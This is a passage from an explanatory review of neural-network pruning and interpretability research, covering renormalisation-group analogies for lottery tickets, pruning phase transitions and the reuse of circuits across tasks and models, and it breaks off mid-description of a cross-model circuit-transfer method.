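Redman and colleagues first applied the method to ResNet-50, an image classifier with four main blocks. They used data from earlier pruning experiments on networks that had started from either random weights or weights pre-trained on ImageNet.

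| ResNet-50 | σ₁ | σ₂ | σ₃ | σ₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random start | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.07 | −0.68 |
| CIFAR-100, random start | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| CIFAR-10, pre-trained | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.02 | −0.10 |
| CIFAR-100, pre-trained | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.10 | −0.16 |
| Pre-trained only, no further training | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.08 | −0.24 |

In every row, the first three blocks are relevant and the last is irrelevant. Redman and colleagues conclude that the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models belong to similar universality classes, which would explain why Morcos and colleagues could move tickets between them.

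The signs agree, but the values of σ₄ from a random start differ more than tenfold. With an exponent of −0.68, the last block's share falls by about 14% per round, compared with about 1% for −0.05. After ten rounds, the block would have 22% of its original share in one network and 89% in the other. If these were critical exponents, a physicist would take such a difference as evidence of two universality classes.

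Pre-training brought the two values of σ₄ much closer together, and Redman and colleagues suggest this is partly why tickets from pre-trained networks transfer so well. But pre-training moved the values of σ₂ and σ₃ slightly further apart.

Each row comes from a single experiment, so we can't tell how much the values would vary from one random seed to another. The paper reports that the standard error of λ across rounds was below 5%. But a 5% error in λ changes σ by about 0.22, which is as large as the largest positive value in the CIFAR rows. The actual errors may be much smaller, but the 5% limit is too loose to guarantee even the sign of σ.

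The results for BERT, Google's 2018 language model, look far more consistent. Across ten tasks, including judging sentiment and answering questions, σ for the first of BERT's 12 layers was between −0.058 and −0.052. For the other layers it was between −0.010 and 0.018, and no two tasks differed by more than 0.006 on any layer. Since nearly all these values are close to zero, Redman and colleagues suggest that BERT may be near a fixed point of IMP.

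### Why the exponents tend to agree

The BERT results agree because all ten models started from the same pre-trained weights and, according to a footnote in the paper, the masks for all the tasks came from the same pre-trained model. The ten measurements therefore tracked the deletion of the same weights from nearly the same network. Only the values of the surviving weights could differ, and fine-tuning usually changes these very little. The footnote also applies to the pre-trained image networks.

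Exponents near zero do not show that BERT is near a fixed point in any interesting sense. If we deleted 10% of the weights in every layer at random without retraining, each layer would keep roughly the same share of the total, so every σ would be close to zero even if the network had stopped working.

The measure also guarantees part of the pattern. Shares of one total cannot all grow, so unless they stay constant, at least one block's share must grow, making it relevant, and at least one must shrink, making it irrelevant. This is only approximately true in ResNet-50, because a few weights lie outside the four blocks. Which block's share shrinks may depend more on the network's design than on the task. The last block of ResNet-50 is the widest, and wide layers usually start with smaller weights, so a rule that deletes the smallest weights across the network would tend to prune that block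 most heavily. The final row of the table is consistent with this, since it shows the same signs in a network that had no CIFAR training.

The theory also requires each block's share to grow or shrink at a constant rate, which can't continue because the shares must add up to 1. Take two blocks that each start with half of the total and have growth factors of 1.1 and 0.9. Their shares still add up to 1 after one round, but after ten rounds they would be 1.30 and 0.17. A constant growth factor can therefore be a fair approximation over a few rounds, but it can't be an exact law unless the shares never change.

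Redman and colleagues chose tasks that were already known to exchange tickets. As their theory predicts, these tasks had similar exponents, but this would be much stronger evidence for the theory if tasks that cannot exchange tickets had clearly different exponents.

### Conditions that almost any rule would meet

Redman and colleagues also make a more formal claim, that IMP is an RG scheme and not just similar to one. In the magnet, a projection operator specifies how likely each new arrangement of block arrows is, given the old arrangement of single arrows. It has to meet three conditions:

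- It is never negative.
- It respects the symmetries of the system.
- Its values add up to 1 over all the new arrangements.

For IMP, they define an operator that equals 1 for the neuron activity that the pruned and retrained network produces and 0 for any other activity. The operator is never negative, so it meets the first condition. They argue that it meets the second because pruning only removes connections, so the formula for a neuron's activity keeps its form until a whole layer disappears. It meets the third because a fixed random seed makes training and pruning deterministic, so only one outcome is possible.

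None of these arguments depends on deleting the smallest weights. A rule that deleted the largest weights, or weights picked at random with a fixed seed, would also meet the conditions until it removed a whole layer. The conditions are loose in physics too, where a block arrow may copy the arrow in one corner of its block. Meeting them is therefore a reasonable minimum, but it can't explain why IMP finds better tickets than other rules.

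The calculation in physics relies mainly on another equation, which gives the energy of a new arrangement by summing the exponential of the energy (up to a sign convention) over all the old arrangements that lead to it. This keeps the thermodynamics of the magnet unchanged and determines the new forces. Redman and colleagues quote this equation but check only the three conditions. In IMP, the new weights come from retraining and need not satisfy a similar equation. Pruning also removes weights but usually leaves the number of neurons the same, whereas blocking reduces the number of arrows.

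In *Iterative Magnitude Pruning as a Renormalisation Group*, Hassan (2023) accepts the formal claim but lists several gaps in the analogy. IMP has no clear counterpart of the correlation function, which describes how strongly distant parts of a magnet influence each other. In the model magnet, the same force acts between all neighbouring pairs, while every weight in a network can be different. It is also unclear what corresponds to the starting weights, on which a winning ticket depends.

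### The attempt to measure a critical exponent

The power law for a pruned network's error is a better test, because its exponent γ describes how the whole network behaves. Models in the same class should have the same γ. Redman and colleagues estimated γ for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Their estimates were −0.14, −0.11 and −0.07 from a random start, and −0.16, −0.06 and −0.03 after pre-training with simCLR, a fivefold difference between CIFAR-10 and SVHN in the pre-trained case.

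They do not claim that these values show universality. They had only two or three random seeds for each network, and the curve they fitted had several adjustable parameters, including one they had added. The error curves looked more alike when plotted together than the exponents suggested. They recommend using more seeds and the better curve-fitting methods that physicists use. So the one quantity that could have placed these networks in a universality class in the physicists' sense has not yet been measured reliably.

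The framework is still useful because it replaces a vague idea of task similarity with a quantity that researchers can calculate for each task separately. It can also be tested, since a pair of tasks with matching exponents but incompatible tickets would count against it.

### Tickets for deeper and shallower networks

Redman and colleagues also used the exponents to interpret transfer between networks of different depths. In 2021, Xiaohan Chen and colleagues had adapted tickets to deeper ResNets by copying blocks and to shallower ones by dropping blocks. Tickets from the two smallest networks, ResNet-14 and ResNet-20, transferred worst.

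These networks have three stages, each with blocks that can be copied or dropped. In the first stage, ResNet-14 has one such block, with a σ of 0.23, and ResNet-20 has two, with 0.23 and 0.26. ResNet-56 has eight, ranging from −0.10 to 0.25. All values are averages of three experiments. Redman and colleagues argue that copying the uniformly relevant blocks of a small network gives a large network the wrong balance between blocks. This is plausible, but one or two values nearly always look more uniform than eight.

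Chen and colleagues also found that squeezing works best when it drops the later blocks. Redman and colleagues' explanation is that most of the irrelevant blocks in the first stage come early, so dropping the early blocks would remove them. Their numbers for shrinking ResNet-56 to ResNet-32, which has four blocks per stage, give mixed support. The table lists the summed differences between each set of four retained blocks and the four blocks of ResNet-32, taken in order.

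| Stage | Total difference in σ if the first four blocks stay | Total difference in σ if the last four blocks stay |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Third | 0.09 | 0.37 |

Keeping the early blocks gives the closer match in the second and third stages, as the explanation requires, but in the first stage, which the paper uses as its example, keeping the late blocks matches more closely.

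### Two attempts to predict transfer

*Transferability of Winning Lottery Tickets in Neural Network Differential Equation Solvers* (Prideaux-Ghee, 2023) contains the nearest thing to an advance prediction. It uses two small networks that solve equations of motion, one for an oscillator like a mass on a spring that stiffens as it stretches, and the other for a star moving around the centre of a galaxy. Both networks have two hidden layers of 50 neurons, but the first has two outputs and the second has four.

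Prideaux-Ghee first calculated the exponents, found that they were similar, and predicted that tickets would transfer. The output layers had different sizes, so Prideaux-Ghee duplicated the oscillator's output mask to fit the star's network and dropped half of the star's output mask to fit the oscillator's. Transfer worked in both directions, though less well than in image classifiers. It worked best when the two networks solved their equations over similar lengths of time. Prideaux-Ghee took this as strong evidence that the two systems belong to the same universality class.

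Hassan ran nearly the same experiment with the same formula but removed 1% of the weights per round instead of 5%. In principle, σ doesn't depend on this choice.

| System and pruning rate | σ₁ (input layer) | σ₂ (hidden layer) | σ₃ (output layer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator, 5% per round | 0.313 | −0.010 | 0.736 |
| Star, 5% per round | 0.375 | −0.012 | 0.630 |
| Oscillator, 1% per round | 2.478 | −0.171 | 5.245 |
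| Star, 1% per round | 2.645 | −0.121 | 4.428 |

The signs agree in all four rows, but Hassan's values are 7 to 17 times as large. The larger of Hassan's values are also hard to explain by pruning alone. When IMP removes the smallest 1% of weights, it removes at most 1% of their total magnitude, so deletion alone cannot push any σ above 1. An exponent of 5.245 means the output layer's share grows by about 5.4% in such a round. Nearly all of that growth would have to come from retraining, or else the two studies calculated σ differently.

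The agreement in signs is not very informative here either. In the oscillator network, 2,500 of the 2,650 weights connect the two hidden layers. If the two small outer layers gain share, this large group must lose some, but the loss is small relative to its size, so its exponent will be close to zero. Two unrelated tasks might well give the same pattern in this design.

The power laws for the error disagree more seriously. Prideaux-Ghee reported similar values of γ for the two systems, with 9.61 for the oscillator. Hassan found slopes of about −7 for the oscillator and −36 for the star. A fivefold difference would put the systems in different classes by the usual standard in physics.

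Yet tickets also transferred in Hassan's experiment. The oscillator's masks worked on the star's network as long as they kept at least 75% of the weights. Sparser masks gave errors at least ten times those of the full network, although below 65% they did better than the star's own masks. At a density of 75%, however, a mask removes only a quarter of the weights, and two random masks would have an expected overlap of 0.60. A comparison with random masks of the same density would therefore have been useful, but neither study reports one. The studies also did not include a system whose exponents predicted that transfer would fail.

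### Other reasons a ticket might transfer

More recent work suggests how a ticket could transfer between tasks that do not share a universality class. *On How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields* (2024) builds on a finding by Pellegrini and Biroli, who pruned fully connected image networks. Each first-layer neuron initially receives input from the whole image, but after many rounds of IMP its input comes mainly from a small patch of neighbouring pixels. Engineers build this same arrangement into image classifiers by hand. Pruning in a single step produces the pattern less clearly.

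According to the 2024 paper's hypothesis, IMP produces local patches by maximising the kurtosis of the neurons' preactivations. In the earlier example of summed random numbers, by contrast, each coarse-graining step reduced the excess kurtosis. Local patches are useful for almost any photograph, so a ticket with this structure could transfer between image tasks that had little else in common. Such a ticket would be the kind of generic component that researchers have to rule out before claiming shared circuits.

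*Double-Scoring* (2026) compares masks directly, using strong lottery tickets, which are subnetworks that perform a task without any training of their weights. All the tasks used the same frozen network, so only their masks differed. Masks for related tasks often overlapped heavily, and the overlap seemed to rise with the similarity of the tasks. Because the weights never change, the overlap can't come from shared trained features. But the paper's judgments of similarity rest on intuition, and the overlaps show reuse only within one set of weights.

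Successful transfer can also be weak evidence if the original network performs badly. In *Uncovering Critical Features for Deepfake Detection through the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2025), a ticket with 60% of its weights removed reached 61.2% accuracy when transferred from one collection of faked faces to another. The full network reached only 59.9%, so the ticket could match it without being very accurate.

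The exponents could be tested with the design of *A Second-Order Perspective on Pruning at Initialization and Knowledge Transfer* (2025). That study divides 100 ImageNet categories into ten tasks, prunes a pre-trained network using one of them, and tests the pruned network on the other nine. It states its predictions before the experiments, but they do not come from the RG. If σ were calculated for all ten tasks beforehand, the same design could show whether similar exponents predict transfer better than a simple judgement of which tasks look alike.

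### Pruning as a phase transition

Two groups of physicists have since asked whether a network breaks down at a sharp phase transition as pruning goes on. In *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*, Pesce, He and Caldarelli (2026) pruned fully connected and convolutional networks in 5,000 small steps, retraining the surviving weights after each step without resetting them. In a convolutional network, each neuron takes input from a small patch of the image. Each network learned to recognise handwritten digits or handwritten Japanese characters.

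Accuracy stayed nearly constant for most of the pruning and then collapsed. In the fully connected networks, this happened when only about 1% of the connections remained. Near that point, Pesce and colleagues fitted power laws to the accuracy and to the variety of the network's answers. They describe the exponents as "qualitatively consistent" and suggest a common universality class. But qualitative agreement is a low standard for critical exponents, and they tested only four combinations of network and task. For one of these, the fully connected network on Japanese characters, they could not determine the exponents reliably.

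Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026), in *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*, switched neurons off at random and varied the proportion separately during training and testing. The loss on handwritten digits fell with more training data when few neurons were off at either stage, but rose with more data when few were off in training and many in testing. When 10% of the neurons were off in training, the boundary between these two regimes was at about 60% off in testing, where the loss hardly depended on the amount of data.

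Pan and colleagues compare this boundary to a Berezinskii–Kosterlitz–Thouless transition, where the correlation length grows faster than any power law near the critical point. They support the comparison by rescaling results from different amounts of data, but these amounts range only from 10,000 to 60,000 images. That is a narrow range for distinguishing such growth from an ordinary power law. The boundary also appeared in networks of several widths and depths.

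Pesce and colleagues found ordinary power laws instead, so if both groups are right, the type of transition depends on how researchers prune. Neither group moved a subnetwork from one task to another, so their results are not direct evidence about whether a shared universality class explains transfer.

Pesce and colleagues tested which details of a pruned network matter. They repeatedly picked two surviving connections and swapped their ends, so that every neuron kept the same number of connections but was connected to different neurons. The rewired networks could still learn, though not as well as the original model. Networks with the same total number of connections placed at random could not learn. The number of connections at each neuron therefore seems to matter a good deal, and exactly which neurons are connected may matter less.

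## Circuits in language models compared across tasks

Researchers can show that a pruned subnetwork works for a second task without knowing what it computes. For a few circuits in language models, they know roughly what each part does, so they can check whether a model uses the same parts for the same purpose in two tasks. If a model had a separate circuit for every task, a full list of its circuits would be about as hard to understand as the model itself.

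### Two tasks and one set of heads

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for such reuse in GPT-2 Medium. Their first task was indirect object identification, the earlier example in which "John gave the drink to" should be followed by "Mary". Earlier researchers had found the circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small, and Merullo and colleagues found much the same circuit in the larger model:

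1. Induction heads and similar heads detect that "John" occurs twice.
2. Inhibition heads turn this into a signal that steers later heads away from "John".
3. Mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it into the prediction.

GPT-2 Medium also has a negative mover head, which attends to "John" and makes it less likely as the next word.

The second task, Coloured Objects, looks quite different. After a solved example, the prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. If the question is about the pencil, the model again detects the repeated word, and content gatherer heads carry the information to the end of the prompt. Mover heads then copy "blue". The repetition helps the model find the right answer here, rather than rule out a wrong one as in the first task.

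Merullo and colleagues found both circuits using path patching, a form of activation patching in which a changed head can affect only chosen later parts of the model. They kept the top 2% of heads at each stage. Of the 32 heads in at least one of the circuits, 25 were in both, a Jaccard overlap of 0.78. Two random circuits of the same sizes would overlap by about 0.04. Of the other seven heads, the three inhibition heads and the negative mover were only in the first task's circuit, and three content gatherers were only in the second's.

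GPT-2 Medium gave the right colour only 49.6% of the time, although it always chose one of the three listed. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours. Merullo and colleagues therefore forced the inhibition heads and the negative mover to attend only to the two wrong colours, as they would to the wrong name in the first task. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes.

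The rise in accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had to know the right answer to direct the heads' attention to the wrong colours. The negative mover head lowers the probability of whatever it attends to, so changing that head alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. The effect of the inhibition heads is better evidence, because changing only these raised accuracy to 81.5% and reduced the mover heads' attention to the wrong colours, as the circuit for the first task predicts. Part of that circuit therefore seems to work in the same way on a very different prompt.

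Merullo and colleagues also examined two less similar tasks, completing the end year of a war and naming a country's capital. Only 3 of the 18 parts in the circuit for years also belonged to the circuit for indirect objects, and 4 belonged to the one for Coloured Objects. The circuit for capitals shared 4 of its 16 parts with both of those circuits, all of them mover heads. By comparison, 25 of the 29 heads in the circuit for indirect objects also belonged to the one for Coloured Objects.

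Merullo and colleagues picked Coloured Objects because it seemed to need a strategy similar to the first task's, so their result shows that reuse can happen but not how common it is. The overlap was also smaller in the larger model. The two tasks shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. However, several heads from the first task's list in GPT-2 XL still acted as mover heads in the second, so the two tasks may share a method without relying on the same heads.

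### Shared computation or general machinery

When two circuits overlap, the tasks may share a specific computation, such as finding a repeated word and using it to choose what to copy. The circuits may also overlap because both use generic components, such as the early MLPs that turn each token into a form later layers can use. Ablating either kind of shared component harms both tasks, so we can't tell from that harm which kind the circuits share.

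The distinction between specific and general heads is also a matter of degree. Mover heads help to copy names, colours and capitals but contribute much less to completing years, so whether they look specific or general depends on which tasks are compared.

Circuits for two tasks can overlap even just because the answers take the same form. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its comparison of two yes-or-no tasks. The parts that help with both tasks may weigh the evidence, or they may just produce the answer.

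### Ablating another task's circuit

The most direct test for general machinery so far is Li and Subramani's *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). They studied five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, each with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic (evaluating expressions like "true and (false or true)"), indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard sets of ARC science exam questions.

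They built a consensus circuit for each task in three steps:

1. Score every unit of the model on each of 1,000 prompts. The main scoring method, EAP-IG, is a version of edge attribution patching that averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and original prompts.
2. Keep the top 10% of units for each prompt.
3. Put a unit in the consensus circuit if it made the top 10% on at least half of the prompts.

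The units were components (attention heads and whole MLPs) in one version and single MLP neurons in the other. Each model had between 234 and 1,188 components and at least 229,000 MLP neurons. Li and Subramani also repeated the experiments with a second scoring method, relevance patching (RelP).

They then measured reuse, necessity and the specificity gap. Reuse is the average share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the consensus circuit, so it measures how consistent the circuits are within a task. Necessity compares the damage from ablating the consensus circuit with the damage from ablating a random set with the same number of units of each type. For example, if a model scores 100% normally, 80% with the random set ablated and 20% with the consensus circuit ablated, the necessity is 0.6. The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated, minus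 the average it loses when each of the other five tasks' circuits is ablated.

| Units and scoring method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 |

With EAP-IG, ablating another task's component circuit did almost exactly as much damage as ablating the task's own. Neuron circuits were much more task-specific, but they covered only about 4% of the neurons that mattered on a typical prompt. These experiments replaced activity with zeros. The contrast between components and neurons remained when Li and Subramani used average activity instead. With EAP-IG, the gap in damage between ablating a task's own circuit and another task's was then 1.6 points for components and 36.1 for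 neurons.

The component circuits overlapped mainly because they contained many of the same MLPs. In the two Gemma models, over 93% of the components in the EAP-IG circuits were MLPs. Each model has only 26 MLPs, and a typical circuit has about 23 components. Two random sets of 23 MLPs out of 26 would overlap by about 0.79, so we can learn little about the tasks from the observed overlaps of 0.62 to 1.00.

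This also makes the small specificity gap harder to interpret. A model that loses most of its MLPs will probably fail at any task, whichever circuit the researchers ablate. The gap could therefore be near zero even if each circuit contained a few parts that only its own task needed.

Li and Subramani partly addressed this by separately ablating the components that two circuits shared and those that belonged to only one, using only components that ranked in the top 10% on every prompt. Ablating the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the components exclusive to addition's circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, ablating the exclusive components harmed other tasks about as much as their own, or more. So at least one task had a clearly specific part, which doesn't show in the overall gap of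 0.7 points.

In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components (14 MLPs and 3 attention heads) belonged to all six circuits. One head attended mostly to the marker at the beginning of the text. Another attended to digits in the addition task and to names in the indirect object identification task. Such a head could be useful for many tasks without doing anything specific to one of them.

### When reuse is high but ablation does little

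Boolean logic shows why reuse within a task isn't enough. Its component circuits had high reuse but low necessity, meaning that the model kept using the same parts, but removing them did little more damage than removing random ones. In Gemma 2 2B, this is probably because the model could barely do the task. It scored 51% in one set of experiments, where guessing would give 50%. But Qwen3 4B scored 88%, so poor performance may not explain the result in every model.

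Li and Subramani also followed OLMo-2-1B through training. Reuse was highest during the first 32 billion tokens and then declined, even though the model performed near chance on most tasks for most of training. A model can therefore consistently use the same components before it can do a task, presumably because the prompts look alike.

The opposite problem appeared with indirect object identification, where ablating the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani found the same in Gemma 2 2B using sparse autoencoder features as units. Removing the consensus circuit, made up of the 256 features that recurred on at least half of the prompts, left accuracy at 100%, but removing each prompt's own top features made the correct name far less likely. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name vary from prompt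 to prompt and so are missing from the consensus circuit.

In these experiments, changing the scoring method also altered the circuit more than changing the task did. For a single task, the component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP overlapped by only 0.23 on average, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

Li and Subramani argue that earlier studies of reuse did not separate shared algorithms from general machinery. This is a fair criticism of overlap figures in general, but Merullo and colleagues included two less similar tasks and found much less overlap. Their figure of 0.78 also counted only attention heads. In Li and Subramani's results, much of the overlap between component circuits came from MLPs, and the neuron circuits contained no attention heads. These newer results therefore don't show that the heads Merullo and colleagues found are general machinery.

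### Combining circuits for related operations

If circuits are reusable building blocks, it should be possible to combine them. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) tried this in *Circuit Compositions* with a transformer of about 58 million parameters that they had trained to edit strings of symbols in ten ways. For each edit, they used gradient descent to find a small set of neuron activations that reproduced the model's output when the rest were replaced with averages.

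Most pairs of circuits overlapped by 0.20 to 0.30. The circuits for reversing a string, swapping its first and last symbols, and moving its first symbol to the end overlapped more, by 0.36 to 0.42. These figures are above chance for small circuits, but the largest circuit kept 39% of the activations, and two random circuits of that size would overlap by 0.24.

The three circuits that overlapped most still performed relatively poorly on each other's tasks. The circuit for writing a string twice could copy a string once with 90% accuracy, but the circuit for copying could not write a string twice. This makes sense if copying is one step in the longer task. Consistent with this, most of the copy circuit lay inside the other circuits.

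Mondorf and colleagues also found that a faithfulness score can overstate how well a circuit transfers to another task. The copy circuit had a faithfulness of 0.64, out of a maximum of 1, on the task of swapping the first and last symbols of a string. Swapping leaves the middle of the string unchanged, so a circuit that only copies will get most positions right. At the positions where the right answers for the two tasks differed, the copy circuit's faithfulness was 0.01.

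They then merged pairs of circuits by keeping every activation that belonged to either circuit. The clearest success was on a task called echo, which repeats the last symbol of a string. Neither the circuit for writing a string twice nor the circuit for reversing it could do echo alone, but the merged circuit reached 78% accuracy.

Merging could also destroy abilities. The circuit for echo scored 93% on that task, but only 6% after Mondorf and colleagues merged it with the circuit for reversing. If the circuits were independent modules, adding one should not disable the other so completely. The successful merges are also hard to interpret without a random control. A merged circuit contains more of the full model, which can do all ten tasks, so adding the same number of randomly chosen activations might sometimes restore an ability too.

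### Arithmetic in digits and words

Arithmetic makes it easier to vary a problem's wording without changing the calculation. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models (0.6 to 32 billion parameters) the same additions and subtractions in digits and in the words of three languages. They defined each format's circuit as the top 1% of MLP neurons and compared the circuits for words with the one for digits.

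| Format | Median accuracy | Mean overlap with the circuit for digits |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

The overlaps were small in absolute terms but larger than the roughly 0.005 expected by chance. Models whose English circuit overlapped more with their digit circuit were more accurate in English (a correlation of 0.75). The relationship was weaker in Spanish, and in Italian the correlation of 0.47 was not statistically significant.

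Individual problems followed a similar pattern. When a problem in words barely engaged the circuit for digits, the model almost always got it wrong. Strong engagement made a right answer more likely but did not guarantee it. Components that every prompt engages equally could not produce this difference, but problems that are easy for a model might engage many circuits more strongly. In Llama 3.1 8B, de Varda and colleagues found that engagement still helped to predict right answers after they accounted for the model's confidence, although confidence was the better predictor in Spanish and Italian. They acknowledge that they can't say what the shared neurons compute.

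*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compares the circuits for arithmetic in symbols, computer code and word problems. The overlap between all three circuits was highest at a fairly small circuit size and fell as the circuits grew. The paper argues that a large pool of generic neurons would have made the overlap rise steadily. This is reasonable evidence against a large pool, but a small group of generic neurons that ranked highly on every task could produce the same peak. Comparing these circuits with those for tasks without arithmetic would help to settle this.

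Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared circuits across tasks in five models. They asked the models either to calculate an expression such as 2 * 1 + 3 or to spell out the same expression in words. They also tested language tasks, such as choosing a singular or plural verb. The circuits for calculating in digits and in words were similar, but calculating an expression and spelling it out used different circuits. Arithmetic and language circuits were largely separate.

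This seems to conflict with the heavy overlap that Li and Subramani found between addition and unrelated tasks. One likely reason is that Kisako and colleagues compared edges, keeping at most the top 5% in two of their three settings, whereas Li and Subramani compared components. Two tasks can use the same MLPs through different edges.

Circuits for different tasks shouldn't be expected to have an overlap near 1, because even circuits for variants of the same task don't. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports average overlaps of 0.30 to 0.66 between circuits for variants of one task, again using the top 5% of edges. A large overlap also doesn't guarantee that a circuit will transfer between variants. In one case, two variants had an overlap of 0.46, far above the chance level of about 0.03, but one variant's circuit had a faithfulness of only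 39% on the other, whose own circuit reached 93%.

### Controls that separate the explanations

Each of these controls deals with a different reason why two circuits might look alike.

| Control | What it helps to rule out | Researchers who used it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated tasks | Machinery that every task needs | Merullo and colleagues; Li and Subramani; Kisako and colleagues |
| Random sets of the same size | Damage that removing any parts would cause | Li and Subramani; Merullo and colleagues, for the content gatherers |
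| The same expression with a different task | Overlap due to similar prompts | Kisako and colleagues |
| Using one task's circuit on another task | Overlap between circuits that can't do each other's work | Mondorf and colleagues; Kisako and colleagues |
| Swapping activity between tasks | Parts that carry different information in each task | Merullo and colleagues came closest, by setting attention by hand |

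Comparing a circuit with random sets of components can show that the circuit matters, but not that it is specific to the task, since ablating machinery that every task needs would also do more damage than ablating a random set. Merullo and colleagues used this control for one step of their circuit. When they stopped the content gatherer heads from attending to the question, accuracy on Coloured Objects fell to 35%, about what guessing among three colours would give. When they did the same to three random heads from the same layers, accuracy was about 50%.

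Swapping activity between tasks would be the most direct test of whether shared parts do the same job. A researcher could record the output of the inhibition heads on a sentence about John and Mary and insert it into a prompt about coloured objects. If the heads carry the same kind of signal in both tasks, the model should avoid a colour that the researcher can predict from the position of "John". This is an interchange intervention between two tasks rather than between two inputs for one task. Kisako and colleagues transferred only the list of edges in a circuit, and all the activity came from prompts for the task they were testing. Their method can show that a set of connections works for two tasks, but the connections might carry different information in each.

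## Circuits compared across models and model sizes

Even well-controlled evidence that one model reuses a circuit does not show whether another model would form the same one. Researchers comparing separately trained models first have to decide how to match attention heads and neurons across them, and the similarity they find depends a good deal on that choice.

### Heads, neurons and training time

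The first broad evidence for shared structure in language models came in 2022, when Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in models with more than one layer. These heads formed during a short period early in training.

The evidence for universality is weaker for individual neurons. In 2024, Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds and found that only 1 to 5% of neurons had counterparts in the other models that responded to the same inputs. The models may still have learned the same features, because superposition spreads a feature over many neurons and each model may spread it differently.

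*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The same kinds of heads appeared after similar amounts of training text in models of different sizes. Individual heads sometimes changed roles later, but other heads took over their earlier roles and the algorithm stayed the same. All the Pythia models learned from much the same text, so shared data could explain part of this agreement.

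Circuits seem to be less similar across models for more complicated tasks. According to *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), three models with different architectures and about a billion parameters each formed induction circuits within the first 0.3 to 2% of training, but they used different circuits for tasks that combine simpler operations. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for modular arithmetic were 52 to 82% similar in structure across GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models, but cautions that a claim of universality would need much broader evidence.

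### A language model without attention

Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, has no attention heads. Each layer keeps a running summary of the text, called its state, and updates it with every token. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared a Mamba model with 130 million parameters to a Pythia transformer with 160 million. Both had been trained on the same text, split into the same tokens, so they differed mainly in architecture.

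Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each layer's output. For each Pythia feature, they searched Mamba for the feature whose activity correlated most closely with its own over a million tokens. For comparison, they ran the same search on a Pythia model trained from another seed and on new SAEs for the original Pythia.

| Where they looked for a match | Average best correlation |
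|---|---|
| New SAEs on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| Pythia model with a different seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

Changing the architecture lowered the average score by only 0.02 more than changing the seed did. Most of the shortfall from a perfect score of 1 appeared even when the researchers retrained only the SAEs. When they compared neurons instead of features, they found almost no similarity between the two models.

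The closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to one token, such as a punctuation mark or a prefix. Any model that processes the same tokens would probably learn these. Features for more complex patterns usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Even so, more than 60% of Pythia's features had matches in Mamba about as good as those in the second Pythia model, so simple features can't explain the whole result. The comparison slightly favours Mamba, which has 24 layers to Pythia's 12 and so has twice as many candidates for a chance match.

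Wang and colleagues also traced the induction circuit in Mamba with path patching. In the earlier example, "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", it would work as follows:

1. Layer 17 has a local convolution, which mixes each token with the three before it. When the model reaches "and", the convolution combines "Durs" and "ley".
2. The layer writes this combination into its state.
3. When "Durs" appears again, the model uses it to retrieve "ley" from the state.

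A transformer stores the link between the two tokens at "ley", one position earlier than Mamba does. Wang and colleagues do not know why Mamba stores the link later, and they describe their comparison of the circuits as qualitative.

Here two systems with different parts run the same algorithm, which is closer to universality in physics than a shared attention head would be. But the task leaves few alternatives, because any model that continues a repeated sequence in this way has to link each token to its successor and look up the link later.

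### Transferring a circuit to a larger model

If circuits recur across model sizes, a circuit found in a small model should help to predict the one in a larger model. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tested this with Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-2 models. They first gave every attention head and MLP in the small model a score for its importance to a task. They then trained a matrix W to convert these into scores for the larger model's components. From the Llama model with 1 billion parameters to the one with 3 billion, W converts 528 scores into 700. Each training step works like this:

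1. Multiply the small model's scores by W to predict a score for each component of the larger model.
2. Convert each predicted score into a number m between 0 and 1.
3. Run the larger model on a corrupted prompt, but set each component's activity to m × (its activity on the original prompt) + (1 − m) × (its activity on the corrupted prompt).
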